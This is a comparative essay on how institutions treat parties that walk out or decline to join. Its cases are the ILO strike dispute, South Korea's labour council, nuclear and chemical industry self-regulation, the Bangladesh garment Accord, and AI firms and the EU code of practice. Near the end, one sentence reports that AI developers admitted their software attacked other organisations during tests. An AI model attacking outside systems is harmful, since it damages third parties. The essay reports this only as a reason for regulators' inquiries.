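The ILO's employers' group has kept its seats throughout its longest dispute. A Committee of Experts, whose 20 members serve as individuals, reviews how states apply ILO treaties. The Committee on Standards, a tripartite committee at the annual conference, then selects some of the cases the experts have criticised for public discussion. The experts gradually came to read Convention No. 87, the 1948 treaty on freedom of association, as protecting the right to strike, although the treaty never mentions strikes.

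The employers had questioned since 1989 whether ILO Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. In 2012 they refused to discuss any case that relied on this reading, according to the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026). The two sides could not agree on a list of cases, so the Committee on Standards examined none that year, on strikes or any other subject.

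The employers objected that the treaty did not protect strikes. They also said the experts had no authority to interpret it, because the ILO's constitution gave that task to the International Court of Justice.

The committee resumed work by leaving the right to strike out of its conclusions on Convention No. 87, as it has done since 2012. A joint declaration in 2015 partly eased the dispute but, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), did not settle whether the treaty protected strikes. The omission kept the employers involved but disadvantaged the workers. The experts could still criticise a government that banned strikes, but the committee, where employers, workers and other governments might have criticised it together, did not address the ban.

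In July 2023 the workers' group asked the ILO to send the question to the Court, which the employers had named as the proper interpreter. The ILO's executive, the Governing Body, has 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers, so the workers could outvote the employers if they won over slightly more than half of the governments. In their original request, the workers also asked whether the experts had authority to interpret the treaty. The final version left that question out, which probably made the request easier for some governments to support. The Governing Body approved the request that November.

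One participant argued that the Court should decline to give an opinion because doing so would in effect decide a dispute between employers and workers without their consent and would endanger tripartite dialogue. The Court replied that the parties had already made sustained efforts to settle the matter and that the ILO's constitution expressly allowed the request.

On 21 May 2026 the judges held by ten votes to four that the Convention protects the right to strike. They reasoned that it lets unions organise their "activities", that a strike is an activity in the ordinary sense of the word, and that nothing in the text excludes it. They did not say how far the right extends, which leaves open matters such as strikes in the emergency services. Countries differ over such matters, as Roberto Suarez Santos of the International Organisation of Employers had pointed out in the Standard's *Top UN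 court to rule on right to strike*.

Jeffrey Vogt, a lawyer for a workers' rights organisation, thinks the employers lost on both objections. In *The ICJ Upholds a Right to Strike Under Convention No. 87*, he stresses the Court's statement that it may give "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies. That is a considerable endorsement of the experts, but the Court used their views to confirm its own reading of one treaty and declined to consider the question about their powers that the Governing Body had removed. An employers' representative could accept the opinion and still deny that the experts may say which restrictions on strikes are lawful.

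The opinion is also not binding. UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026) reported that the Governing Body was expected to consider what to do next at its November session. The opinion's practical effect will depend on whether the employers agree to discuss strike cases again in the Committee on Standards. If they agree, the Court will have given them a way to drop a position they had held for 14 years without conceding it to the unions. Otherwise, the workers will have won the legal argument but will still lack a committee willing to apply the opinion.

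### South Korea's absent federation

The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions (KCTU), one of South Korea's two main union federations, has never joined the Economic, Social and Labor Council, which advises the president. It joined the council's predecessor in 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, but left in February 1999 after the government made it easier to lay workers off and legalised agency work. The KCTU said the body existed to extract concessions from workers and approve what the government had already decided. The other main federation, the Federation of Korean Trade Unions (FKTU), has usually represented labour there alone.

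KCTU leaders have tried several times to rejoin the council, including in 2005 and 2019, but their members have stopped them. In 2020, in talks outside the council, the leadership helped draft a tripartite agreement on the Covid crisis, then pulled out 15 minutes before the joint announcement because of opposition inside the federation, according to 황's *돌아온 민주노총*.

The most recent attempt had better prospects. President Lee Jae-myung asked the KCTU in April 2026 to join the council, and his labour minister was a former KCTU chairman. Yang Kyung-soo, the current chairman, proposed three conditions: that the council work by consensus, let individual industrial unions take part, and change its name. The 서울신문 editorial *노동시장 현안 첩첩인데, 사회적 대화 걷어찬 민노총* (2026) noted that the council was willing to discuss all three.

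On 7 October Yang put the question to a meeting of delegates. 김 (2026), in *민주노총, ‘경사노위 복귀’ 결정 못해…정족수 미달로 표결 무산*, reported that 1,061 of the federation's 1,766 delegates were present at the start. After three hours of debate, so many opponents had walked out that only 790 delegates remained, 94 short of a quorum, so there was no vote. Yang suspected that the opponents left because the motion would have passed.

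The delegates who stopped the vote may not have spoken for most members. 오마이뉴스's *두 개의 사회적 대화, 민주노총의 다른 선택* reports that the KCTU had surveyed 4,863 members shortly before, and 87.8% viewed social dialogue positively. But it is much easier to approve of dialogue in general than of this council, and the survey does not show how members would have voted on Yang's terms.

Yang explained the opponents' fears in a radio interview the next day (허, 2026, *'사회적대화 참여 불발' 양경수 "기울어진 운동장 들어가자니 우려·걱정 많은 듯"*). He had asked for a rule that the council would decide nothing if the KCTU objected, but delegates still worried that the government would act alone when the talks failed. Their worry was justified, because a veto inside an advisory council cannot stop a government from passing a law. They needed a limit on the government's conduct outside the council, which the council had no power to offer.

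Events that autumn made the fear more concrete. In September the KCTU joined separate tripartite talks on labour exemptions in planned special economic zones. During the talks, the ruling party introduced a bill containing such exemptions. Eom Gil-yong, who was standing against Yang for the chairmanship, cited this as proof that the federation had gained nothing by taking part.

The leadership election became the next contest over the council. Kim (2026), in *KCTU runoff begins Sunday as candidates clash over social dialogue*, reported that Yang won 36% in the first round and Eom 32%, with a runoff to end on 10 December. Both eliminated candidates endorsed Eom. If all their voters followed them, he would win by about 370,000 votes to 227,000. That result would not clearly show what voters thought of dialogue, since one of the eliminated candidates, Choi Jun-sik, had said it was necessary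 and mainly criticised Yang's haste. On the eve of the runoff, the KCTU had been outside the council for more than 27 years.

Eom wants the federation to negotiate with the government without employers present. More seats or a different voting rule cannot satisfy a party that objects to tripartite talks themselves. The government had already moved partway towards his demand. In February 2026 the labour ministry started regular meetings with each union federation, and separately with the main employers' federation. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't to form panel with labor, sparking concerns of union overinfluence* (2026) reported fears that this would weaken the council before its relaunch. The ministry said the meetings were meant to reduce distrust and would not reach agreements. They may well have reduced distrust, but they also gave the KCTU access to ministers without the compromises that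 a seat on the council would require.

If the KCTU returned, the FKTU, which had stayed, would have to share its position as the voice of labour on the council. Under the rule Yang described, the KCTU could also block an agreement the FKTU wanted. A general consensus rule would give employers a veto too, and they could use it to refuse the four-day week and later retirement age that Yang hoped to win in the talks.

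### Whether concessions teach others to leave

The usual objection to giving a party new powers in return for coming back is that members who stayed and gained nothing then have a reason to walk out too. The usual reply is that a board that never changes will lose its members anyway, because industries and unions change and the original terms stop suiting them.

Both arguments fit in one comparison. Suppose a party wants a change worth *g* to it, and being absent costs it *d*. It sees a chance *q*_out of getting the change by leaving and a chance *q*_in of getting it by asking from its seat. Leaving pays if

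(*q*_out − *q*_in) × *g* > *d*.

Suppose a party values a change at 10 and would lose 2 by being absent from the board. If the board never grants changes to members who ask, and the party thinks a walkout has a 30% chance of success, the expected gain from leaving is 3. That exceeds the loss of 2, so the party leaves. If a regular review gives it a 20% chance from inside, leaving adds only 1, and it stays. If another party then walks out and wins, raising the apparent chance of success outside to 50%, leaving adds 3, and the review no longer keeps the party in. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a board needs to make changes available to members who stay, as well as being careful about what it gives to those who leave.

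A party can also benefit from staying away. KCTU members who oppose returning to the council believe that sitting on it harms workers by making bad policies look as if labour had agreed to them. A party that believes this will leave even if it has no hope of winning a concession, so a policy of never bargaining with parties that refuse to comply would not stop it from leaving.

The record partly supports the objection. American labour won new powers by leaving the wage board in 1951, and its leaders walked out again in 1972, but Nixon refused to bargain for their return. The two events were 21 years apart and had separate causes, but union leaders with long careers could remember the first. The ILO's experience is evidence against the objection, because the American return in 1980 did not start a series of departures. Poland gave notice in 1984, after an ILO inquiry criticised its treatment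 of the Solidarity union, but withdrew the notice before leaving. Few members could have imitated the United States successfully, because no other member paid a quarter of the budget.

So the danger is greatest when the other parties are about as important as the returning party and the concession goes to that party alone. A government can reduce this danger by offering changes that everyone can use, as the ILO did with secret ballots, and by leaving the disputed ruling in force. Promising a future review offers less protection than it appears to. The wage board's majority promised one in February 1951, but the labour members left anyway. They had just lost a vote by six to three, and the same nine people would have conducted the review.

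## Using insurers, buyers and fellow members instead of the state

An industry safety body usually has no statutory powers. It cannot seize a plant, as Roosevelt did, or bar a firm from its trade, as FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, can under powers from Congress. It has to put pressure on a firm that refuses to comply through people the firm depends on, such as its insurer, its customers and the heads of other companies. American nuclear utilities, American chemical makers and the Western brands that buy clothes from Bangladesh have all tried to police themselves without the state, with very different results.

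### Four kinds of private pressure

Peer ranking relies on embarrassment. The body grades its members and shows the grades to every chief executive, so the head of the lowest-ranked firm has to face colleagues who know that its plant endangers their business too. For this to work, the executives must respect the inspectors who give the grades, and the group must be small enough for its members to know one another, because a low rank causes little embarrassment in an industry of several hundred firms.

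Insurers can make it expensive for a firm to refuse to comply. Suppose repairs to a plant would cost a firm $20 million, and its insurer adds $3 million a year to the premium until the firm makes them. Ignoring interest, a firm that expects to run the plant for another 15 years saves money by making the repairs, but one that plans to close it in five would rather pay the extra $15 million. An insurer that refuses cover can get both firms to make the repairs, if neither can operate without insurance or buy it elsewhere. Either way, the insurer needs reliable reports on the plant, which an inspecting body can supply.

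Buyers can enforce a standard by agreeing to drop any supplier that fails an inspection. This works only if the buyers account for most of the supplier's sales and each keeps to the agreement when the supplier offers it a discount. Competition law can also be an obstacle, since rival firms that agree to punish another firm may be breaking it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's 2000 study of the chemical industry, gives this legal risk as one reason the industry's association had so little control over its members.

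Referral to a regulator is the closest thing a private body has to a backstop. The regulator must have the power to act and some willingness to use it. Members must also believe that referral is rare. If they expect every bad report to reach the government, they will stop showing inspectors their problems, and the body will find few cases worth referring.

### The nuclear utilities' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission of inquiry recommended that the industry set its own standards of excellence and check that companies met them. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta before the end of the year, and every company with an American nuclear plant joined.

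The utilities had a stronger motive than most industries, because another serious accident at any plant might have turned the public and Congress against all of them. The title of Joseph Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews to describe how poor safety practices had been before Three Mile Island, and he credited the institute with much of the improvement that followed.

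The institute sends a team to each plant, with some members on loan from other utilities. They watch the staff at work and compare what they see with written objectives, such as one that managers monitor the station's activities to improve them. The team presents its findings to the chief executive at an exit meeting. In the 1980s the institute also gave each plant an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5, and it returned sooner to plants with poor grades. The grades were not public, but chief executives heard one another's at a private annual conference.

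Insurers also saw the institute's reports. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual company owned by the utilities, which share the cost of one another's accidents. As a condition of insurance, NEIL asked Philadelphia Electric to have the institute send NEIL every evaluation of the utility's reactors. Philadelphia Electric agreed in November 1984. A utility that shut the evaluators out would therefore have had to explain why to its insurer.

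### Peach Bottom before the shutdown

Philadelphia Electric ran Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania station with two working reactors, and co-owned it with other utilities. The institute's president, Zack Pate, described his dealings with the company in a letter to a committee of its directors on 11 January 1988. Austin, the company's president and chief operating officer, sent a copy to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with his own covering letter (Austin, 1988).

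By Pate's account, the evaluators saw in December 1984 that the plant's performance was getting worse. Plant managers hesitated to enforce standards, partly because they expected head office to overrule them. The institute came back early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". Senior managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that Pate followed it with a special letter. In April 1986 he sent a small team to check on progress and met Everett and Austin privately, after operators had mishandled the control rods.

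According to Austin, the company started an improvement programme in 1985 and a more comprehensive one in 1986, and then reorganised its nuclear management. The evaluators raised the grade to 4 that autumn. Late in 1986 the company also placed six General Electric engineers on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers complained to the company's managers about the operators' behaviour, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC.

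In March 1987 the NRC's regional office confirmed that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. NRC testimony (1988) described the conduct as pervasive and known to shift supervisors and operations managers. On 31 March the commission ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut the plant. The commission explained in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) that it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would operate the reactors safely, and it blamed corporate managers as well as the operators.

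The institute had not discovered that operators were sleeping on shift. Its evaluators had correctly reported weak supervision and poor attitudes for more than two years, but they had raised the plant's grade less than five months before the shutdown. The NRC acted on information from insiders. Operators can stay awake while a team is visiting, so an inspecting body also needs a way to hear from people who work the night shift.

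### The letter to the directors

In April 1987 Everett asked the institute to form a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the plant's recovery. The company then sent its recovery plan to the NRC in August without giving the panel a proper chance to review it. Later that month Pate briefed the directors' committee at its request. He told them that the plan might well persuade the NRC to let the plant restart, but that the company's basic approach to running reactors had not changed.

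Austin objected, telling Pate in September that a firm of consultants had traced the trouble to the plant and not to head office. The next day the firm's president told Pate that its root causes were in the corporate organisation, and that he had made this clear to Everett and Austin some weeks before. On 14 September the company nevertheless gave its own version to the NRC's commissioners, who did not accept it. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that a spokesman called the chairman's rebuke "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give".

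The institute returned the plant to the lowest grade that month. At a meeting in October, Everett asked the evaluators, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised the company. In December the company refused to show the institute its internal investigation of the sleeping, and agreed only after a long argument by telephone. The file was about seven inches of interview notes with no summary. At least one witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others mentioned video games and rubber-band fights.

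In his January letter, Pate told the directors that senior management was at fault. Operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, he wrote, but nobody in the corporate organisation appeared to have been held accountable. He added that moving the same managers to new positions would not help. He also asked Everett to send copies to NEIL, to the utilities that owned the rest of the plant, and to the NRC's chairman and senior officials.

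When Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January, he wrote that it raised "no new substantive issues" but that senior management accepted full responsibility. By then the company was looking for an outsider to lead its nuclear operations. Austin and Everett gave up their posts within a few months. The NRC voted in April 1989 to let the plant restart, after a shutdown that had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

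### What the institute did and what the regulator did

King and Lenox write that the institute has twice disclosed its assessments to the NRC, which in one case then ordered a shutdown. That sequence does not fit Peach Bottom, where the NRC ordered the reactors shut down without any referral from the institute, more than nine months before Pate asked the company to pass on his letter.

The institute contributed by bypassing Everett and Austin and telling the directors that they needed different executives. The NRC had also criticised the company's management since at least June 1986, and its staff took the institute's concerns into account when reviewing the restart plan. The directors might have replaced both men without Pate's letter, but they would have found it harder to dismiss a warning from people who ran reactors themselves, particularly once the insurer, the co-owners and the regulator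 were about to read it.

Pate had used poor grades, early visits and private meetings for more than two years before the shutdown. They led to programmes and reorganisations but no change on the night shift. NEIL was entitled to every evaluation during that time, but Pate's chronology mentions no action by the insurer. The same arguments carried more weight once the NRC had intervened at Peach Bottom and the company was paying for replacement power every day. Rees, as King and Lenox quote him, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", meaning that the utilities listened to their institute because they knew the NRC might intervene.

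Rees also pointed to conditions that few industries share. There were not many nuclear utilities, and regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to one that did not.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a worse accident in 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the industry's own polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. The association's members, about 180 companies, produced most of the industry's output.

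Members promised to follow ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in all. The codes listed things to manage but set no limits on emissions. A company could satisfy the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by redesigning a chemical process or using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had not expelled anyone when King and Lenox wrote.

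King and Lenox wanted to know whether companies in the programme cleaned up faster than others. They collected the toxic emissions that 3,606 American chemical plants had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. To add up different chemicals, they weighted each by its danger. If plant *i* released *e*_cit pounds of chemical *c* in year *t*, its total was

*E*_it = Σ_c *w*_c *e*_cit,

where the weight *w*_c is one divided by the smallest spill, in pounds, that a company must report to the authorities. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

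They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry that year, and subtracted that estimate from the plant's actual emissions. A positive result meant the plant was dirtier than similar plants. They averaged the results for each company, giving larger plants more weight, and measured progress by how far the average fell from one year to the next.

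Companies were more likely to belong to the programme if they were large, well known, dirtier or in a dirtier branch of the industry. King and Lenox judged how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name. This membership pattern fits the idea that a large firm has its own reasons to protect an industry's reputation, but it also suggests that some companies joined to deflect criticism. After joining, members reduced their emissions relative to their peers more slowly than non-members did.

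The paper treats that last result cautiously. It was no longer statistically significant after allowing for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would make their relative performance look worse than it was. And toxic emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, so members could have been improving, though no faster than other firms.

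### Later studies and the certification rule

A company might join the programme because its plants are unusually hard to clean up, and comparing it with non-members would then make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. Pressure from local regulators on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead the company to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member's plant as well. That pressure gives Dow no direct reason to run the Louisiana plant differently, so any change there is more likely to come from the programme.

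The method assumes that cleaner technology does not spread from one of a company's plants to another. The paper, which used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution in the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so this amounts to losing nearly four years of progress. The earlier version, which used a somewhat different sample, mostly found no effect. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

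The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety. Their main estimate in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) was that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Matching members' plants with similar non-member plants gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

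Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, suggested that plants may follow safety rules out of self-interest. An explosion destroys the owner's equipment, whereas neighbours suffer most of the harm from routine emissions. A company can therefore gain from following good advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks that it does. But Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant reduction in members' accidents between 1995 and 2010, so the benefit may have been limited to the early years, or other companies may have caught up.

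Campaigners had meanwhile tested the programme more simply. In 1992 they telephoned 192 plants and asked nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public. Of the 58% that responded, only 17%, or about 19 plants, answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. When the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to supply the information.

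In June 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by outside auditors. The rule applied from 2005, and members had to be certified by the end of 2007 and renew every three years. The industry was already citing its reforms to answer critics. When Michael Lenox presented his findings again, the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) carried a reply that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification.

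Third-party certification addressed one of the main criticisms of the programme, but studies have found no clear effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible change in emissions. A 2013 draft had reported a fall, but the published version did not confirm it. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

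One likely reason is that the auditors certified a company's management practices, not its emissions, so a company with good paperwork could pass even if its process was old and dirty. In an essay for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King argued that effective programmes need impartial evaluation and some outside power to discipline members, such as campaigners or the threat of regulation. Responsible Care had added impartial evaluation but still had little outside power to discipline its members.

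Government inspectors may even have treated chemical companies more favorably just for being members. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that the federal workplace safety agency made fewer planned inspections of members' plants, and possibly more lenient ones, although the overall chance of an inspection was no lower. The nuclear regulator, by contrast, gave utilities a reason to satisfy their institute.

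### The Bangladesh Accord

The Rana Plaza collapse of 24 April 2013 killed more than 1,100 people. Most were garment workers whose managers had sent them inside even though cracks had appeared in the walls the day before.

Unions and campaigners already had a factory safety agreement waiting for signatures. PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, had signed it in 2012, and the German retailer Tchibo had followed, but it needed four companies to take effect. Gap had taken part in the talks but left to start its own inspection scheme. On 13 May, after the collapse, H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothing, agreed to sign a stronger version. Several of its European rivals did so the same day, and within a week more than 30 companies had joined.

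Over the Accord's five years, companies paid up to $500,000 a year, depending on how much they bought. Engineers inspected the factories and published the results, and the companies had to make sure that their suppliers could afford the repairs. If a factory still refused to make them, every signatory had to warn it and then stop buying from it. A factory with other customers could often have ignored a single brand's threat to leave, but under the Accord it could lose most of its European business at once.

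The brands' promise to arbitrate disputes was binding too. A union had to complain to the steering committee first, but if it won in arbitration, a court in the company's home country could enforce the award. In 2016 the two international union federations that had signed the Accord brought cases against two brands, whose names stayed confidential. They alleged that the brands had failed to get suppliers to finish repairs on time or to help make the work affordable. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, before the arbitrators reached a final decision. They evidently settled to remove the threat of an enforceable award, although no court ever had to enforce one.

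### Walmart, Gap and the Alliance

Walmart and Gap would not sign the Bangladesh Accord. Gap said it was ready to join if the unions changed the clause on settling disputes, because it feared lawsuits in American courts. Walmart said it would inspect its 279 Bangladeshi factories itself. The legal risk may have been real, but PVH and Abercrombie & Fitch, which faced the same courts, accepted it.

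In July 2013 the two holdouts and 15 other companies founded the Alliance. Its members also committed themselves for five years, paid fees and agreed to stop buying from factories that would not make repairs. But without union signatories, no union could take Walmart to arbitration for breaking the agreement. The two organisations compare as follows at the end of 2018, when the Alliance closed:

| | Accord | Alliance |
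|---|---|---|
| Companies | about 200 | fewer than 30 |
| Factories | about 1,600 | about 700 |
| Repairs from first inspections completed | about 90% | 93% |
| Factories cut off | more than 100 | more than 170 |
| Unions' part in running it | half the seats on the steering committee | no union signatories |
| Could unions force a company into arbitration? | yes | no |

By these figures, the Alliance did as well on repairs and was more willing to drop factories. But both organisations reported their own results, and dropping the slowest factory raises the average. If nine factories have finished their repairs and a tenth has done none, the average is 90%. Dropping the tenth raises it to 100%, although no more repairs have been done and that factory's workers are no safer.

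The two records are also hard to separate. Several hundred factories supplied companies in both groups, and in 2013 the two organisations and a national inspection programme agreed on common technical standards. These standards limited how much easier the Alliance's rules could be than the Accord's, and a worse record would have embarrassed Walmart and Gap every time the Accord published its own. The Alliance's results may therefore be partly due to the Accord, which the Alliance's founders had refused to join.

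The two differed most in how they could be enforced against the brands. Workers could not hold the Alliance companies to their promises, though this hardly mattered while the companies remained committed. If a large member had lost interest, only the other companies could have objected, and they might have welcomed the precedent.

### What replaced them

Most of the large signatories joined a second Accord in 2018. But a Bangladeshi factory owner whom the Accord had cut off went to court, and the High Court ordered the Accord to close its office by the end of November. The office stayed open through months of appeals, and in May 2019 the Accord agreed with the manufacturers' association to hand over its work. Although its private contract bound companies from many countries, the Accord still needed the Bangladeshi state's permission to inspect buildings in Bangladesh.

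The RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council took over the inspections in June 2020. Its board seats are divided equally among brands, unions and factory owners. The unions' share therefore fell from half to a third, and the owners gained votes on how the council inspects their factories.

The brands' promises to the unions moved to a separate contract, the International Accord, in September 2021. It keeps binding arbitration and has since expanded to Pakistan. The current version's first three-year term ran from November 2023 to the end of October 2026, with automatic renewal for three more years. As of 2026, a council with local owners on its board inspects the factories, and the International Accord binds the brands that buy from them.

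Former Alliance members, including Walmart and Gap, set up a smaller organisation called Nirapon in 2019. A factory owner sued it too, and after a court suspended its work in Bangladesh, it moved its operations out of the country. Neither Walmart nor Gap signed the International Accord in 2021 or its renewal in 2023.

### What held large firms in

Philadelphia Electric argued with the institute for about three years but stayed a member because it had no alternative. There was no rival institute, its insurer wanted the evaluations, and the company could not run a reactor without satisfying the NRC. Its membership gave the evaluators access to the plant and to the directors, which they would have lost if the company had left.

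Large chemical companies had little reason to resist the programme, because they benefited from the industry's reputation and decided for themselves how much to do in return. Membership stayed high on paper, but a chemical company that did nothing about its emissions was much harder to spot than a clothing company that had refused to sign.

The Accord required more of companies and had less leverage over them before they signed. A retailer needs no licence to buy shirts from an unsafe factory abroad, and Walmart's American customers kept shopping there. Companies that signed were bound for five years by a contract they had accepted within weeks of the Rana Plaza disaster, when refusing looked worst. Walmart and Gap, which did not sign, could point to the Alliance while they waited for public attention to fade. At each renewal, the unions had to persuade the brands to sign again, without a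 recent disaster on that scale to put pressure on them.

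## What happened when AI developers declined codes and shared tests

Walmart and Gap could stay out of the Accord because no law required retailers to join. AI developers could likewise decline to sign a European code of practice in 2025 and a declaration in Paris in 2026, and they can decline whenever Britain asks to test a model before release. Only the European code is backed by a law that binds companies whether or not they sign.

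### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires all companies that supply general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks.

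On 10 July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a code that shows companies one way to meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while companies that decline give up the legal certainty this provides, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

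Meta declined eight days later. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews (2025) reported. The second complaint resembles the one employers made at the ILO, that experts had read duties into a legal text. The first seems to contradict the Commission, which offered the code as a source of certainty, but both could be right. The code helps companies see what the Commission wants, but a company that doubts the Commission's reading of the Act may not want to commit to it.

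On 31 July Elon Musk's company xAI said it would sign only the code's safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "an over-reach", according to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*. The Commission allows companies to sign only some chapters, but they cannot rely on the code for the chapters they leave out, so xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

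The drawback of letting companies choose chapters is that each can leave out whatever it finds most burdensome. In this case, though, it secured xAI's commitments on the most serious risks. xAI might have signed an all-or-nothing code, but its statement suggests that it would more likely have refused.

Most of the other large Western developers signed in full. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories on 1 August, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral AI. Anthropic also signed. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had criticised the code.

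A year later, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. A few small firms may have withdrawn, as signatories can at any time, but all the companies that Euronews had named were still listed. Meta was not on the list, and neither were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, whose absence the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also notes.

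### How the Commission treats companies that did not sign

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explained in advance what a refusal would involve. A company that does not sign the code must report the measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a "gap analysis" comparing them with the code's measures. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Commission will know less about what it is doing. For signatories, the Commission will focus on checking that they follow the code.

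Meta has therefore not escaped the code's contents by declining to sign. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office expects companies to sign the code or comply with its three chapters another way. In practice, officials measure every company against the voluntary code. Meta could still answer a gap analysis by arguing that the Act does not require the missing measures, and the Commission would have to decide whether to contest that.

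The AI Office could do little about such an answer until 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers over these models began. It can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €150 billion, the maximum fine is €4.5 billion.

The AI Office's evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A unit that small depends heavily on what companies disclose about themselves. Every company that stays outside the code gives it more to read, so the extra questions the AI Office threatens to ask would also add to its own work.

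According to Mätzler, the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that cannot be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by the 26th. One set covered how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. The other covered copyright and training data.

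Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said that the security questions had gone to about ten companies and the copyright questions to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Euractiv and Mondaq had both reported that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions. Virkkunen also said that the Commission had sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work, because the models had become so advanced that they were increasingly hard to judge.

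Virkkunen confirmed that these questions also went to the signatories OpenAI and Anthropic, and to some Chinese companies. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their software attacked other organisations during tests. Those admissions would have given officials reason enough to ask. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received the security questions because the Commission had already been talking closely with some of them. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal inquiries.

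These criteria concern what a company had disclosed, and signing is only one indication of that. Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. The Commission did not publish a list of the companies it contacted, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta has had to answer more questions than the companies that signed.

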